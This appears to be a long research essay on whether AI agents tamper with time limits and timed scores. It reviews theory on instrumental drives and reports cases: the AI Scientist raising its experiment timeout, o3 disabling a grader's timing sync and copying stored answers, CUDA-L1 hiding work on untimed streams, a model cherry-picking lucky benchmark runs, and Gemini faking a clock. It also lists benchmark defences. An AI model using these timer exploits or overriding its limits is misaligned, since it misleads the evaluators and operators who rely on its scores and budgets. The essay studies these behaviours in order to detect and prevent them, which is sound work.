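Time is on that list. An agent whose score depends on a clock reading is in the same position as the robot with the register, and a goal about the real world instead of the reading would remove its reason to tamper with the clock. An agent under a hard cutoff may already have such a goal, such as writing a good program, and that goal gives it a reason to change the limit. A hard cutoff is also a scheduled shutdown, so both of Omohundro's arguments apply to it.

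The abstract of Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) adds that almost all such systems will protect their "utility measurement systems from corruption". A robot that cares about real wins has a reason to count them accurately, since a false count would mislead it about how well it was doing. But it has no similar reason to keep an accurate count of the hours it has used if that count's only effect is to stop it from playing.

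The distinction gets difficult when the robot rigs its tournament clock and beats players who would otherwise have beaten it. It has gained a lot if its goal is to deliver checkmate, but nothing if its goal is to win under the rules, because those games don't count. Tests of AI agents raise the same question. Suppose a researcher gives each agent two hours to write a program, to find out how well it can do in that time. If one agent secretly takes six hours, its score accurately measures the program's quality but not what the agent can do in two hours.

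On these grounds, one could argue that removing a hard cutoff corrupts the score. The definition used by Everitt and colleagues allows this argument, because what counts as part of the reward process depends on how the designers regard the environment. If the scoring program gives zero to any run that took more than two hours, the clock reading is an input to the reward, and falsifying it is reward tampering. If the program looks only at the finished work, changing the limit isn't reward tampering, although it misleads the researcher just as badly. A small change to the scoring rule can therefore move a case from one category to the other, and I think it is better to accept this than to stretch the definition to cover both.

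An agent that is short of time can also work more efficiently. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes an efficiency drive alongside the drive to acquire resources. On the curve above, an agent that doubled its working speed would reach 93.75 in two hours instead of 75. That is three-quarters of what it could have gained by removing the limit, and it leaves only 6.25 points for tampering to add. The designer of a time limit presumably hopes for this gain in efficiency, but a pure quality maximiser would still tamper to get the last 6.25 points if it lost fewer points than that by doing so.

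Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. The model divides the universe into regions, and the agent cares about the final state of some and is indifferent to others. Its resources determine what it can do in each region. A "free lunch" is a course of action in one region that needs no resources from elsewhere, never leaves the agent with less than it had, and at some point gives it something more. They show that if the agent is indifferent to a region where it was producing nothing, adding a free lunch there never makes its final result worse.

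For a budget, the configuration file that holds the timeout is such a region. Under a hard cutoff, the agent is indifferent to the number in the file, but changing it gives the agent more hours. Under a metered charge, the agent is not indifferent to the meter reading, which is part of its score. The model therefore describes tampering with a cutoff much better than tampering with a charge.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because "never worse" includes "no better", as for an agent that has already passed its pass-or-fail task. A tampering attempt that loses the agent 5 points isn't a free lunch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also allow that an agent will leave resources alone if its utility function gives it a specific reason to, but they argue that indifference isn't such a reason, so an agent that is indifferent to the time limit may still remove it.

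### Would a trained agent act on this reason?

Everything so far concerns an agent that really does maximise quality. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that people move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. Bostrom claims that certain aims would help with a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

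For budgets, the worked example shows only that more hours would improve the score. The conclusion that the agent will take them depends on the assumption that it cares only about its score. If the agent also valued staying within its permission at 60 points, none of the cutoffs in the table would be worth breaking.

Much of Thorstad's paper argues against the claim that AI agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent that raises a timeout seeks very little power, and Thorstad accepts that most of us sometimes pursue money and other forms of power. So one can agree with him about disempowerment and still expect some agents to extend their budgets.

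His criticism of the mathematics is more relevant. In 2021 Alexander Turner, who later wrote about the trash-collecting robot, proved with colleagues that keeping options open tends to be optimal. Roughly, they take any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the possible states. If the futures available after one action include a copy of all those available after another, at least as many of the shuffled functions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown, like a hard cutoff, is a state that leads only to itself, so most of the functions favour avoiding it.

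Thorstad objects that shuffling rewards tells us little about any actual agent. An agent that values being shut down at 3 and no other state at more than 2 will shut down, even though most rearrangements of those numbers would make it carry on. He also values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He could not easily have ended up with those values reversed, although the numbers are easy to swap on paper. The theorem does not model how an agent is trained or how it learns what to value.

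Thorstad then imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If agents would go there, building a Dreamland would be an easy solution to the danger. If they wouldn't, because they would see that Dreamland is not very different from being switched off, counting states is not a good way to predict what they would do.

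I find this a persuasive objection to the theorem, but it doesn't affect the worked example. An agent that wants to write a better program has no use for Dreamland, because going there wouldn't improve the program. Its reason to keep running comes from the quality curve, not from the number of states it could visit. The argument for an incentive to extend a hard cutoff therefore doesn't need the power-seeking theorems, but it does assume that the agent wants the best possible result and wants nothing that conflicts with getting more time.

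*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to the theorems and finds "something importantly right" in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. But it also notes that the theorems rely on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and the decisions it faces. It expects such results to predict behaviour better where agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. A few more hours on a server gives an agent far less power than that, so for budgets it is more useful to know what a particular agent is trying to do than what most conceivable agents would do.

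*The Veto Variable* reports that in 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the theorems from optimal agents to agents that learn a goal in training. They argued that an agent whose learned goal is consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad's complaint, although he believes that many of his remarks also apply to the follow-up theorems. *The Veto Variable* adds that we should be careful with these results too, because of Turner's warning that trained agents don't generally aim at reward.

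However, Turner's warning applies differently to different budgets. A robot that has learned to care about trash and not about reward has no reason to press the reward button, or to falsify a meter that only affects its reward. But it might well want a longer shift, because it could collect more trash. An agent that doesn't care about its score can therefore still have a reason to remove a hard cutoff, so evidence that AI agents rarely tamper with their rewards is only weak evidence that they will leave their time limits alone.

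Training may also fail to determine whether an agent cares about staying within a time limit. Suppose agents train on thousands of tasks with time limits they cannot change. An agent that wants to do the best possible work will behave the same, and receive the same rewards, as one that wants to do the best possible work *within the limit*. They would differ only once they encountered a timeout they could edit. Thorstad describes a real case with this structure, in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

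Thorstad thinks that mistakes like this become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments, and that language models are much better than simple agents at understanding what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving tumours to every living human to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

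This is some evidence that a language model can recognise limits that its instructions don't mention. But it is a reply to a question about an atrocity, so it is weaker evidence of what a model will do with a configuration file near the end of a long job. Almost everyone knows that bank robbery is forbidden, whereas an agent that wrote its own experiment script, including the timeout, may have no instructions about whether it can change that timeout.

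## Did the AI Scientist tamper with its timeout?

In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI Scientist, a system meant to do machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper. The company reported that the system had tried to give its own experiments more time by editing their timeout. There is little reason to doubt this, but the evidence that the system broke a rule is much weaker, because the timeout was probably in a file that the researchers had asked it to edit.

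*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that starts from a template, a small working program that might, for example, train a language model on the works of Shakespeare. A language model proposes a research idea, and a coding assistant called Aider, which also runs on a language model, edits the program to test it. The program runs, Aider takes notes on the results, and the cycle repeats up to five times. The system then writes a paper, and another language model reviews it.

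The time limit applied to each run of the experiment program, not to the AI Scientist as a whole. If an experiment took too long, the system sent the problem back to Aider, which could change the code and try again up to four times. Reaching the limit used up one attempt but didn't shut the system down.

### What Sakana AI reported

Sakana AI reported under the heading "Bloopers" that when an experiment hit the timeout, the system "tried to modify its own code to extend the timeout period" instead of making the code faster. The company gave this as an example of the system trying to increase its chance of success. The paper says that the system tried to extend the limit "arbitrarily" and that this happened "in some cases", but not how often. It adds that bypassing an experimenter's constraints has potential implications for AI safety.

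The paper describes two other incidents. In one run, the system added a command that made the experiment program relaunch itself, and the copies multiplied until someone intervened. In another, it saved a copy of its progress at every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The researchers acknowledge that they used "minimal direct sandboxing", meaning little separated the system's code from the rest of the machine, and they recommend strict isolation.

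The story changed as it spread. NISO's *Sakana's AI Scientist Creates a Stir!* (2024), a notice from an American standards body, reproduces the opening of an Ars Technica report, in which the system extends "the time it had to work on a problem". Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* sums up a more dramatic version, in which the AI couldn't write a good paper in the time allowed and hacked itself to remove the limit. But the limit was on running experiments, not on writing the paper, and the one edit Sakana AI illustrated did not remove it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, reports that the edit raised the limit from two hours to four. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the collection, also worked on the AI Scientist.

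### Which file held the timeout?

A pseudonymous commenter, nostalgebraist, compared Sakana AI's screenshots with the code the company had released. In the released code, the system repeatedly prompts Aider to edit an experiment script. A separate program, the harness, starts the script, waits for it to finish and passes on the result. The timeout is in the harness, which the AI Scientist apparently can't modify.

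The code in the screenshot instead compares the current time with a starting time, stored in a variable whose name also appears in the timing code of the released experiment scripts. Nostalgebraist inferred that an earlier experiment script had contained its own timeout, and that the model edited that timeout.

If that is correct, Sakana AI was wrong to say that the system had modified its "own execution script". The system changed the program it was supposed to change, not the program that ran it. The accounts of the relaunching incident give this reading some support. The announcement describes the incident as the system modifying its execution script, but the paper places the change in "the experiment file", so the researchers seem to have used both names for the same file, at least in that case.

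The reconstruction has gaps. The screenshots don't match any of the experiment logs that Sakana AI released, and none of the released scripts has a timeout where the screenshot shows one. Nostalgebraist asked the developers to clarify and acknowledged that the original code might have included a note about the timeout. Two years later, Dharna and colleagues still refer to the system's "own execution scripts" without specifying which file held the timeout.

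They also state that the system ran in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the minimal sandboxing described in 2024. The 2024 description is probably more reliable, because the researchers wrote it closer to the events and it is less flattering to them.

### An error to be fixed

Jimmy Koppel, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, had a simpler explanation. Aider shows a language model an error and asks for a fix. If the error is a timeout, removing the time limit is an obvious fix.

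The paper supports Koppel's description. The system treats a timeout like a crash, returning it to Aider as an error to fix. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that Aider receives the failing code and the error message, then writes a patch.

This way of working also produced a result that the researchers liked. They had forgotten to create an output folder for one of their templates, and in every run that produced a paper, the system caught the resulting error and fixed it. A missing folder and a short timeout both stop an experiment from finishing. The researchers wanted the system to fix only the missing folder, but it would not have learned that from the error messages.

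The relaunching incident looks even more like a misunderstanding. The prompt told the model that "we" would run a certain command after each change, and that the change had to use this command format. Nostalgebraist thinks the model took this as an instruction to put the command into the program. The program then called itself until it crashed, which did not improve its chance of success. Saving a terabyte of checkpoints also just wasted storage.

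Astral Codex Ten concludes that the system wasn't really trying to get more resources. The episode gives no sign of a general desire for time, but under Koppel's explanation the model was still trying to get the program to finish, and a longer timeout helps with that. This is the same incentive as in the worked example, on a small scale.

A system that wanted time for its own sake would probably behave differently in other ways, perhaps by raising the limit before reaching it or looking for the harness. The edits that Sakana AI reported came after a timeout, and the one in the screenshot only doubled the limit, as one would expect from a system fixing an error. But an agent that wanted more time for a pass-or-fail task might do the same, so we can't tell from a single doubling what the system was aiming at.

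### A rule or a move?

Nostalgebraist distinguishes between a limit that is a rule of the game and a limit that is a move within it. Chess players decide how to use the time on their clocks, but they may not add more. In an experiment script, the number of training steps is a move, because choosing it is part of designing the experiment. A timeout in the same script looks like another such number, even if whoever set it meant it as a rule.

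To decide whether the AI Scientist tampered with its timeout, it helps to ask whether the researchers imposed the limit as a rule, whether anyone told the system so, whether the system changed the limit instead of working within it, and whether the change served its objective.

The researchers seem to have meant the limit as a rule, since they call it "our" limit and describe the edit as bypassing a constraint. Their intention matters, just as the designers' intention mattered for the switches on the board of rocks and diamonds. But if nostalgebraist is right, they put the limit in the one file that the system was supposed to rewrite.

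Apparently nobody told the AI Scientist about the timeout in advance. Nostalgebraist found no released prompt or code comment that mentions it or explains the difference between the experiment and the harness. The system would have learned that a limit existed when it hit one, but not who had set it or why.

Programmers often raise timeouts in their own scripts, and the AI Scientist was designed to work without anyone to ask whether that was allowed. One could argue that it should have guessed that computer time costs money, as a new research assistant probably would, but an assistant who was unsure could ask someone.

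Dharna and colleagues describe a nuclear fusion case in which nobody had stated the constraint either. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a controller to hold plasma steady in a reactor. It succeeded by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to do it again. A human engineer would have known to avoid those coils without being told. The team retrained the controller without access to them. Dharna and colleagues conclude that serious failures often come from assumptions that designers forget to write down. That is a good reason to worry about unstated limits, but it makes the timeout edit look more like a mistake by the designers than defiance by the system.

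On the third question, the evidence against the system is stronger. The researchers state that it tried to extend the time limit instead of shortening the run, but they don't report how often it shortened the run instead. In the experiments on language modelling and on grokking (a delayed jump in a network's accuracy on new data), four language models proposed 412 ideas and got 209 of them through the experimental stage. The system must have attempted many repairs in the process. Without counts of the timeouts and of the times the model responded by making its code faster, readers can't tell whether it tried to extend the limit habitually or rarely.

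If the change worked, it probably served the system's immediate objective, because an experiment that times out has failed and two more hours might let it finish. But Sakana AI says only that the system "tried" to extend the timeout. The harness may also have enforced a two-hour limit, in which case changing the number in the script would not have given the experiment more time.

In any case, this was not reward tampering. The AI Scientist used existing language models and did not train them. The nearest thing to a reward was the automated review of the finished paper, which did not use the timeout as an input. Dharna and colleagues also report a case that fits the definition much better. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs to solve mathematical problems, found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match.

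Whether the timeout edit was *budget* tampering depends on what the researchers had permitted. They let the system edit the file and evidently didn't expect it to change the timeout, but they seem never to have told it not to. If permission to edit the file did not cover the timeout, the edit was at least an attempt at tampering by the definition used here, which ignores motive. The edit is weak evidence that the system would have overridden a limit it had been told to respect.

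The case shows that a model can treat a limit as editable simply because it sits in a file the model is editing. Ordinary debugging can lead to this, without any ambition or deceit. An operator who needs an experiment to stop after two hours should therefore keep the limit outside the agent's workspace.

### Later versions of the system

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes the second version, which writes its experiment code from scratch instead of starting from a template. When a program fails, the system records the error, marks the attempt as "buggy" and may return to it later. Two of its four experimental stages end when the computing budget runs out. In one of these, if the experiments finish much faster than the time allotted, the system suggests making them more complex. The paper's account of the method and its evaluation includes no attempt by the system to change a limit.

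In March 2026 *Nature* published an article by Lu and colleagues that covers both versions of the AI Scientist. It gives a timeout of two hours (7,200 seconds) for each experiment in the template-based version and a maximum of one hour in the newer one. The main text and methods don't mention the 2024 edits. Sakana AI's post about the article lists weaknesses such as undeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations, but doesn't mention timeouts.

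The lack of such reports is weak evidence that the behaviour stopped, because these accounts are mainly about the quality of the research. Lu and colleagues found that the automated reviewer gave the newer system's papers higher scores when the system could run more experiments, so an agent aiming for higher scores would still have had an incentive to seek a larger budget.

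## What do agents do when elapsed time is the score?

The timeout that the AI Scientist edited only determined how long an experiment could run. The strongest evidence of AI agents corrupting clocks comes instead from tasks in which the agent must speed up a program and is scored on how long the program takes, so falsifying the clock is reward tampering.

### o3 and the grader's timer

In June 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, reported several cases involving OpenAI's model o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In one task, o3 had to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics processor. An automatic grader calculated the correct answer, compared it with the kernel's answer and timed the kernel.

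o3's kernel skipped the calculation. It found the answer that the grader had already worked out and returned that instead. o3 also interfered with the timing. A graphics processor works separately from the main processor, so a timer has to wait for it to finish before taking the final reading, and o3's code turned off this wait. The kernel therefore appeared almost infinitely fast and still gave the correct answer. o3 made no attempt to hide the trick, which it described in comments in the code.

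METR, which uses "reward hacking" for any way of cheating on a task, counted hacks in 6 of 24 runs of this task. In some of those runs o3 overwrote the grader's timer, and in others it copied the grader's answer. There are no separate figures for the two methods, so at most six runs are known cases of timer tampering.

The task o3 hacked most often was to shorten the running time of a script that fine-tunes a language model. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, which describes an attempt to repeat the finding, adds that the agent had to preserve the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. o3 cheated in all 21 runs, for example by working out the answer in advance and storing it. In that example the clock was accurate, and the script finished quickly because o3 had already done the work.

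Both tasks belong to RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR also tested o3 on HCAST, a much larger set.

| Task | Runs with a hack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel (RE-Bench) | 6 of 24 | 25% |
| Speed up a fine-tuning script (RE-Bench) | 21 of 21 | 100% |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems (RE-Bench) | 12 of 28 | 43% |
| Other RE-Bench tasks that METR counted | 0 of 55 | 0% |
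| All HCAST tasks | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

The two tasks that rewarded speed accounted for about a third of the RE-Bench runs and more than two-thirds of the hacks. That might mean scoring speed invites cheating, but two tasks are too few to be sure. METR offers other reasons for the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made it easier to bypass and may have put the idea of bypassing it in o3's context. The tasks may also have been harder, and o3 worked with different supporting software.

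The counts are probably too low. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where it had found cheating, so it could have missed failed hacks on the other tasks. On HCAST, a second language model screened the runs for cheating. When METR tried both methods on runs by an older Claude model, both found the same two hacks, the screening model found two others, and the search for high scores found one other. The figures in the table come from an early version of o3, although METR saw similar results with the released version.

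METR showed o3 one of the model's own plans to cheat and asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. It could evidently recognise the problem when asked, though this doesn't prove that it was thinking about the user's intention when it made the plan. On some other tasks, o3 consistently maintained that its hacks were what the user wanted.

METR also tried adding instructions to the fine-tuning task, with 20 trials of each version. o3 proposed a hack in its first response in 80% of trials with no added instruction, and in 80% with "Please do not cheat". The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and also when the prompt explained that researchers would use the script in work on Alzheimer's disease. It was 95% when the prompt asked for only methods that the designer probably intended. A difference of two or three trials in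 20 means little, but o3 proposed a hack in most trials whatever the instruction. The AI Scientist had apparently received no instruction about its timeout, so its edit could be explained as a misunderstanding, but that explanation is much weaker for o3's hacks in trials where the prompt asked it not to cheat.

The people who attempt METR's tasks earn money for high scores, and METR knows of only one who cheated as o3 did. METR notes in a footnote that people have more obvious ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and that it does see this on rare occasions. Starting the clock late gives a person unrecorded working time. This is closer to budget tampering than o3's tricks were, because it hides extra work, whereas o3 used false readings to avoid work.

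### When the timer sets the training reward

METR points out that o3 received no reward for its scores in these tests. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat during training, where cheating did earn reward, and carried the habit over to tests that resembled its training. OpenAI hasn't published o3's training runs, so outsiders can't check this directly. A smaller project shows how training can produce the habit.

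Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, trained a language model to write faster versions of 250 programs for graphics processors. The reward for each new program was

running time of the original ÷ running time of the new program

so a program that took half as long earned 2. A graphics processor can work through several queues of operations, called streams, at the same time. The benchmark's timer covered only the main stream. The model began to write programs that created additional streams and did their work there, and the timer stopped without counting it. In the first version of the training, 82 of the 250 programs (32.8%) did this, which produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up overall. The computation itself was no faster.

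The false readings trained the model towards programs that hid their work from the timer and away from programs that didn't, because the training method compares each program with others written for the same prompt. It makes above-average programs more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose the model writes four programs. Three run at the original speed and earn 1 each, and the fourth hides its work and earns 18. The average is 5.25, so training makes the fourth program more likely and the other three less likely.

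Li and colleagues also stored the programs with their scores and put two of them into each later prompt, favouring high-scoring ones. The prompt asked the model to explain why one was faster and to use what it had learned in a new program. A program that had made the timer record too short a time could therefore appear in a later prompt as an example to imitate.

Training strengthens whatever output earned the reward, as in Africa and Ting's experiment with self-grading. All of this can therefore happen without the model aiming for a false reading or detecting that the reading is false.

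To guard against random timing errors, Li and colleagues timed each program repeatedly over 30 minutes, and repeated the measurement on a second graphics processor if the speed-up was more than threefold. These checks wouldn't expose a program that runs work on streams the timer ignores, because it does so in every run and on every machine. Changing the timer to wait for every stream to finish helped. Li and colleagues also added a second model that inspects programs after a sudden jump in reward, and limited the influence of unusually high rewards. With the final system, the average speed-up was 3.12x and the median 1.42x.

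It is unclear whether the programs in *CUDA-L1* tampered with the timer. They moved work to streams that the timer didn't measure, which looks like gaming, whereas o3 overwrote a timer. But the hidden streams arguably also corrupted the input to the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues count as tampering. Either way, locking the timer against edits would not have helped, since the programs didn't edit it.

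Li and colleagues studied one model and one benchmark, but there is evidence that the problem is more general. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of models, one from before and one from after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. The later model exploited flaws in its task more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and 43% in other tasks.

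Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes couldn't get far enough in a task to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether training had rewarded cheating itself or a way of reasoning that leads to it. None of their eight test settings involved a clock. In one, a coding test expected a wrong answer, and in another, the model could reach a sales quota only by recording invalid sales. The result makes METR's explanation of o3 more plausible, but it doesn't show that training encourages tampering with timers in particular.

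Instructions worked better in this study than in METR's. Most models exploited the flaw less often when the prompt named the exploit and prohibited its use, though the rate didn't fall to zero. METR mostly used general instructions, such as "don't cheat". The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and largely different models. Naming the exploit is also of limited use to designers, because they can only do so after discovering the timing trick.

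### Timing exploits in 2026

By 2026 the designers of new benchmarks expected this kind of cheating. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 235 problems from the chip company NVIDIA in which agents try to speed up programs for its graphics processors. When the researchers ran their own agents on it, their checks flagged 14.5% of submissions for reward hacking. The researchers don't report what share of these involved the timer. They sort the exploits into three groups.

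| Exploit | Why the reading is too low | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Concurrency | The program does its work in the background, where the timer doesn't register it | Monitor background activity, forbid extra streams, force all work to finish before the final reading |
| Caching | The program does the work once, while the grader is checking its answer, and reuses the result in the timed runs | Give each run fresh inputs and new memory addresses, and check correctness several times |
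| Environment manipulation | The program replaces the timing functions | Verify before and after the run that these functions are still the originals |

The last group also includes programs that run faster by calculating with less precision than the task requires. Of the exploits in the table, only replacing the timing functions alters the clock. That exploit is also among the easiest to detect, because the grader can compare the functions with the originals without understanding the rest of the program. The grader has to anticipate where a program might put hidden or stored work in order to catch it.

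Lin and colleagues therefore also have a language model read each program before it runs. Some submissions contained precompiled machine code, which a reviewer can't read like source code. New exploits still appear occasionally, so a person examines any program that might become a new standard for comparison. Some of the defences also restrict honest programmers. The ban on extra streams, for instance, rules out a legitimate way to make programs faster.

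Lin and colleagues use a check that can catch even exploits nobody has anticipated. They estimate the shortest time in which the hardware could solve a problem, based on how much arithmetic it needs and how much data it moves, and inspect any program that appears to beat this time. The check would probably have caught o3's kernel, whose apparent running time was almost zero, but it can't catch a less extreme false reading. Suppose the existing program takes 100 milliseconds and the shortest possible time is 50. By the benchmark's formula, a real improvement to 90 milliseconds scores 0.56, while a false reading of 51 scores 0.98 and doesn't set off the check.

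Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026, found another way to get a low time. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), in a test where it had to speed up the training of a language model, it noticed a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved all the relevant computation there. The timed part then only had to look up the result. Anthropic had not seen this trick in these tests before. Anthropic excluded trials that failed its checks from the final scores, and reviewers examined the highest-scoring trials by hand. The model did not alter the clock, so this was gaming, much like o3's stored answer in the fine-tuning task.

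The same document describes a case in which both the clock and the program were genuine. A user had asked the model to make some code faster. The model did so, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, hoping for a lucky measurement. According to its own notes, the code typically took about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 as a new best, which lowered the reported time by 1.4% although the code had not improved.

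This is another example of a task with no natural end, because measurements vary at random and one more run might always produce a lower number. Repeating runs is not tampering with a clock. Scoring the median instead of the best run would have removed most of the benefit of repeating runs. A limit on the number of runs would have ended the search, as long as the model didn't tamper with the limit.

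### A limit that no honest program could meet

A small student experiment tested whether agents cheat more when honest work can't succeed. Four language models each had to write a program that sorted lists of up to 10,000 numbers within a time limit. They could edit every file in the workspace, including the tests. When the limit was achievable, no model cheated. The students then set the limit to 0.1 milliseconds or less, too short for any honest program in the language the models were using. Each model had 12 runs under these impossible limits. GPT-5 mini cheated in all 12, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 10 each, and Llama 4 Maverick in 2.

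Some agents raised the time limit in the test file. In one run, Gemini replaced the clock function with one that reported a thousandth of the elapsed time. Both are reward tampering, since the limit and the clock reading decide whether the program passes.

Several agents that raised the limit described the change as correcting a mistake in the test, which was a reasonable guess when the limit was 0.1 milliseconds. Koppel similarly explains the AI Scientist as treating a timeout as an error to fix. This kind of explanation doesn't fit Gemini's reasoning, because Gemini described its false clock as deceptive before using it.

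The experiment was also designed to provoke cheating. Some prompts threatened the model with shutdown and encouraged it to be creative. With calmer prompts, the number of hacks by Claude Opus 4 fell from 10 to 1, even though there were more runs. Gemini's stayed at 10, and Llama's rose from 2 to 5. The students ran each combination of conditions only once per model, so the differences between models are unreliable.

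Agents also cheat on tasks they could complete honestly. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports a growing number of hacks on GSO, a set of realistic tasks in which models try to make code faster. o3's kernel task had honest solutions too. The scoring may explain part of the difference from the sorting experiment, where a program that met the time limit passed and a lower reading earned no extra credit. When every saving in time raises the score, a falsely low reading raises it too, however good the agent's honest work is.

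### From scored time to limited time

A measurement of speed can be misleading even when the agent has no motive. The researcher Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy themselves faster, so whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the new organism's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it copied itself faster than its parent.

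Copying rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they encountered them. When he changed the inputs to match the normal environment, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test by chance. He solved the problem by monitoring copying rates in the normal environment and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The organisms had evolved to evade his test because it removed the ones it could detect, and they couldn't have intended to deceive him.

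Language models can do more than this, since they can read a grader's code and work out how to defeat it. An agent that can replace the clock function in a grader could presumably also replace the clock that limits its own run, if that clock were equally accessible.

The motive for cheating on a timed score may not carry over to hard cutoffs. Apart from the late-starting humans, the cheats in these cases made work look faster than it was or avoided it altogether. After o3 copied the grader's answer, it had no use for another hour. An agent facing a hard cutoff gains from a false reading only if it would use the extra time to do more work. A model that has learned to take shortcuts might even be less likely to seek extra time than an honest one.

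In *CUDA-L1*, hiding work from the timer earned reward, so training reinforced that behaviour. If agents can't change their own time limits during training, they are never rewarded for extending them. A model could still generalise from one kind of interference to another. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that training mainly on mathematics and coding also increased cheating in other tasks, but by much less than in mathematics and coding.

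In Lin and colleagues' benchmark, agents were scored on how fast their programs ran and had a fixed budget of time and money. The published list of exploits contains several attacks on the timer and none on the budget. This is only slight evidence that the agents left the budget alone, because the researchers were looking for false scores, not overruns, and they don't report whether an agent had any way to tamper with the budget.

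## Do current agents seek more budget when the budget only limits them?

Recent tests show that extra time and tokens often improve an agent's work, but there is much less evidence that agents try to get more of them.

### What more time and tokens are worth

Terminal-Bench is a set of 89 tasks, each with its own time limit, that agents carry out by typing commands on a computer. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fixed faults in the tasks and tested 19 agents on the corrected version. More than half of the failed attempts ended because time ran out. This share varied with the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The grader still checked the work of agents that ran out of time, and 11.8% of the timed-out attempts passed.

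Buchanan and colleagues then gave some of the agents up to 32 times the original limit. Under the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 percentage points higher with OpenAI's Codex harness than with a baseline harness called Terminus-2. With the extra time, this gap closed, and a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Terminus-2 had mostly been slower, so an agent using it would have gained a lot from a longer timeout. The gains eventually ran out, however. At the longest limits, few attempts timed out except those by the small Qwen models, yet some tasks remained unsolved.

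The repairs also show that an agent using the excuse that its timeout was a mistake would sometimes be right, but usually wrong. The task writers had based the limits on their own use of resources, and some limits were too tight even for a known correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues changed the time limit on four of the 89 tasks.

The pattern is similar for tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%, and that a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved it by about 22% on a test of expert academic questions. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks took agents at least 10 million tokens to solve. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

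AISI also compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled person would need. A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1). If an operator gives an agent longer jobs without raising its budget, the agent will run out on the longest ones first.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's tests in more detail in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They measured how much six models improved when the budget rose from the most that evaluators typically allow to a much higher cap.

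| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

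The two software tests gained little here because their usual budgets were already large. The quality curve in the worked example suggests that an agent limited to 1 million tokens on such a task has a strong reason to want more, while an agent with 16 million has almost none. HealthBench is different because even a very small budget was enough.

These gains are probably larger than a user would see. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit up to 999 answers per run and counted the best one. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the tests. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. An agent that can't recognise its own best answer may therefore end up with a worse one by carrying on, contrary to the worked example's assumption that more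 time always helps.
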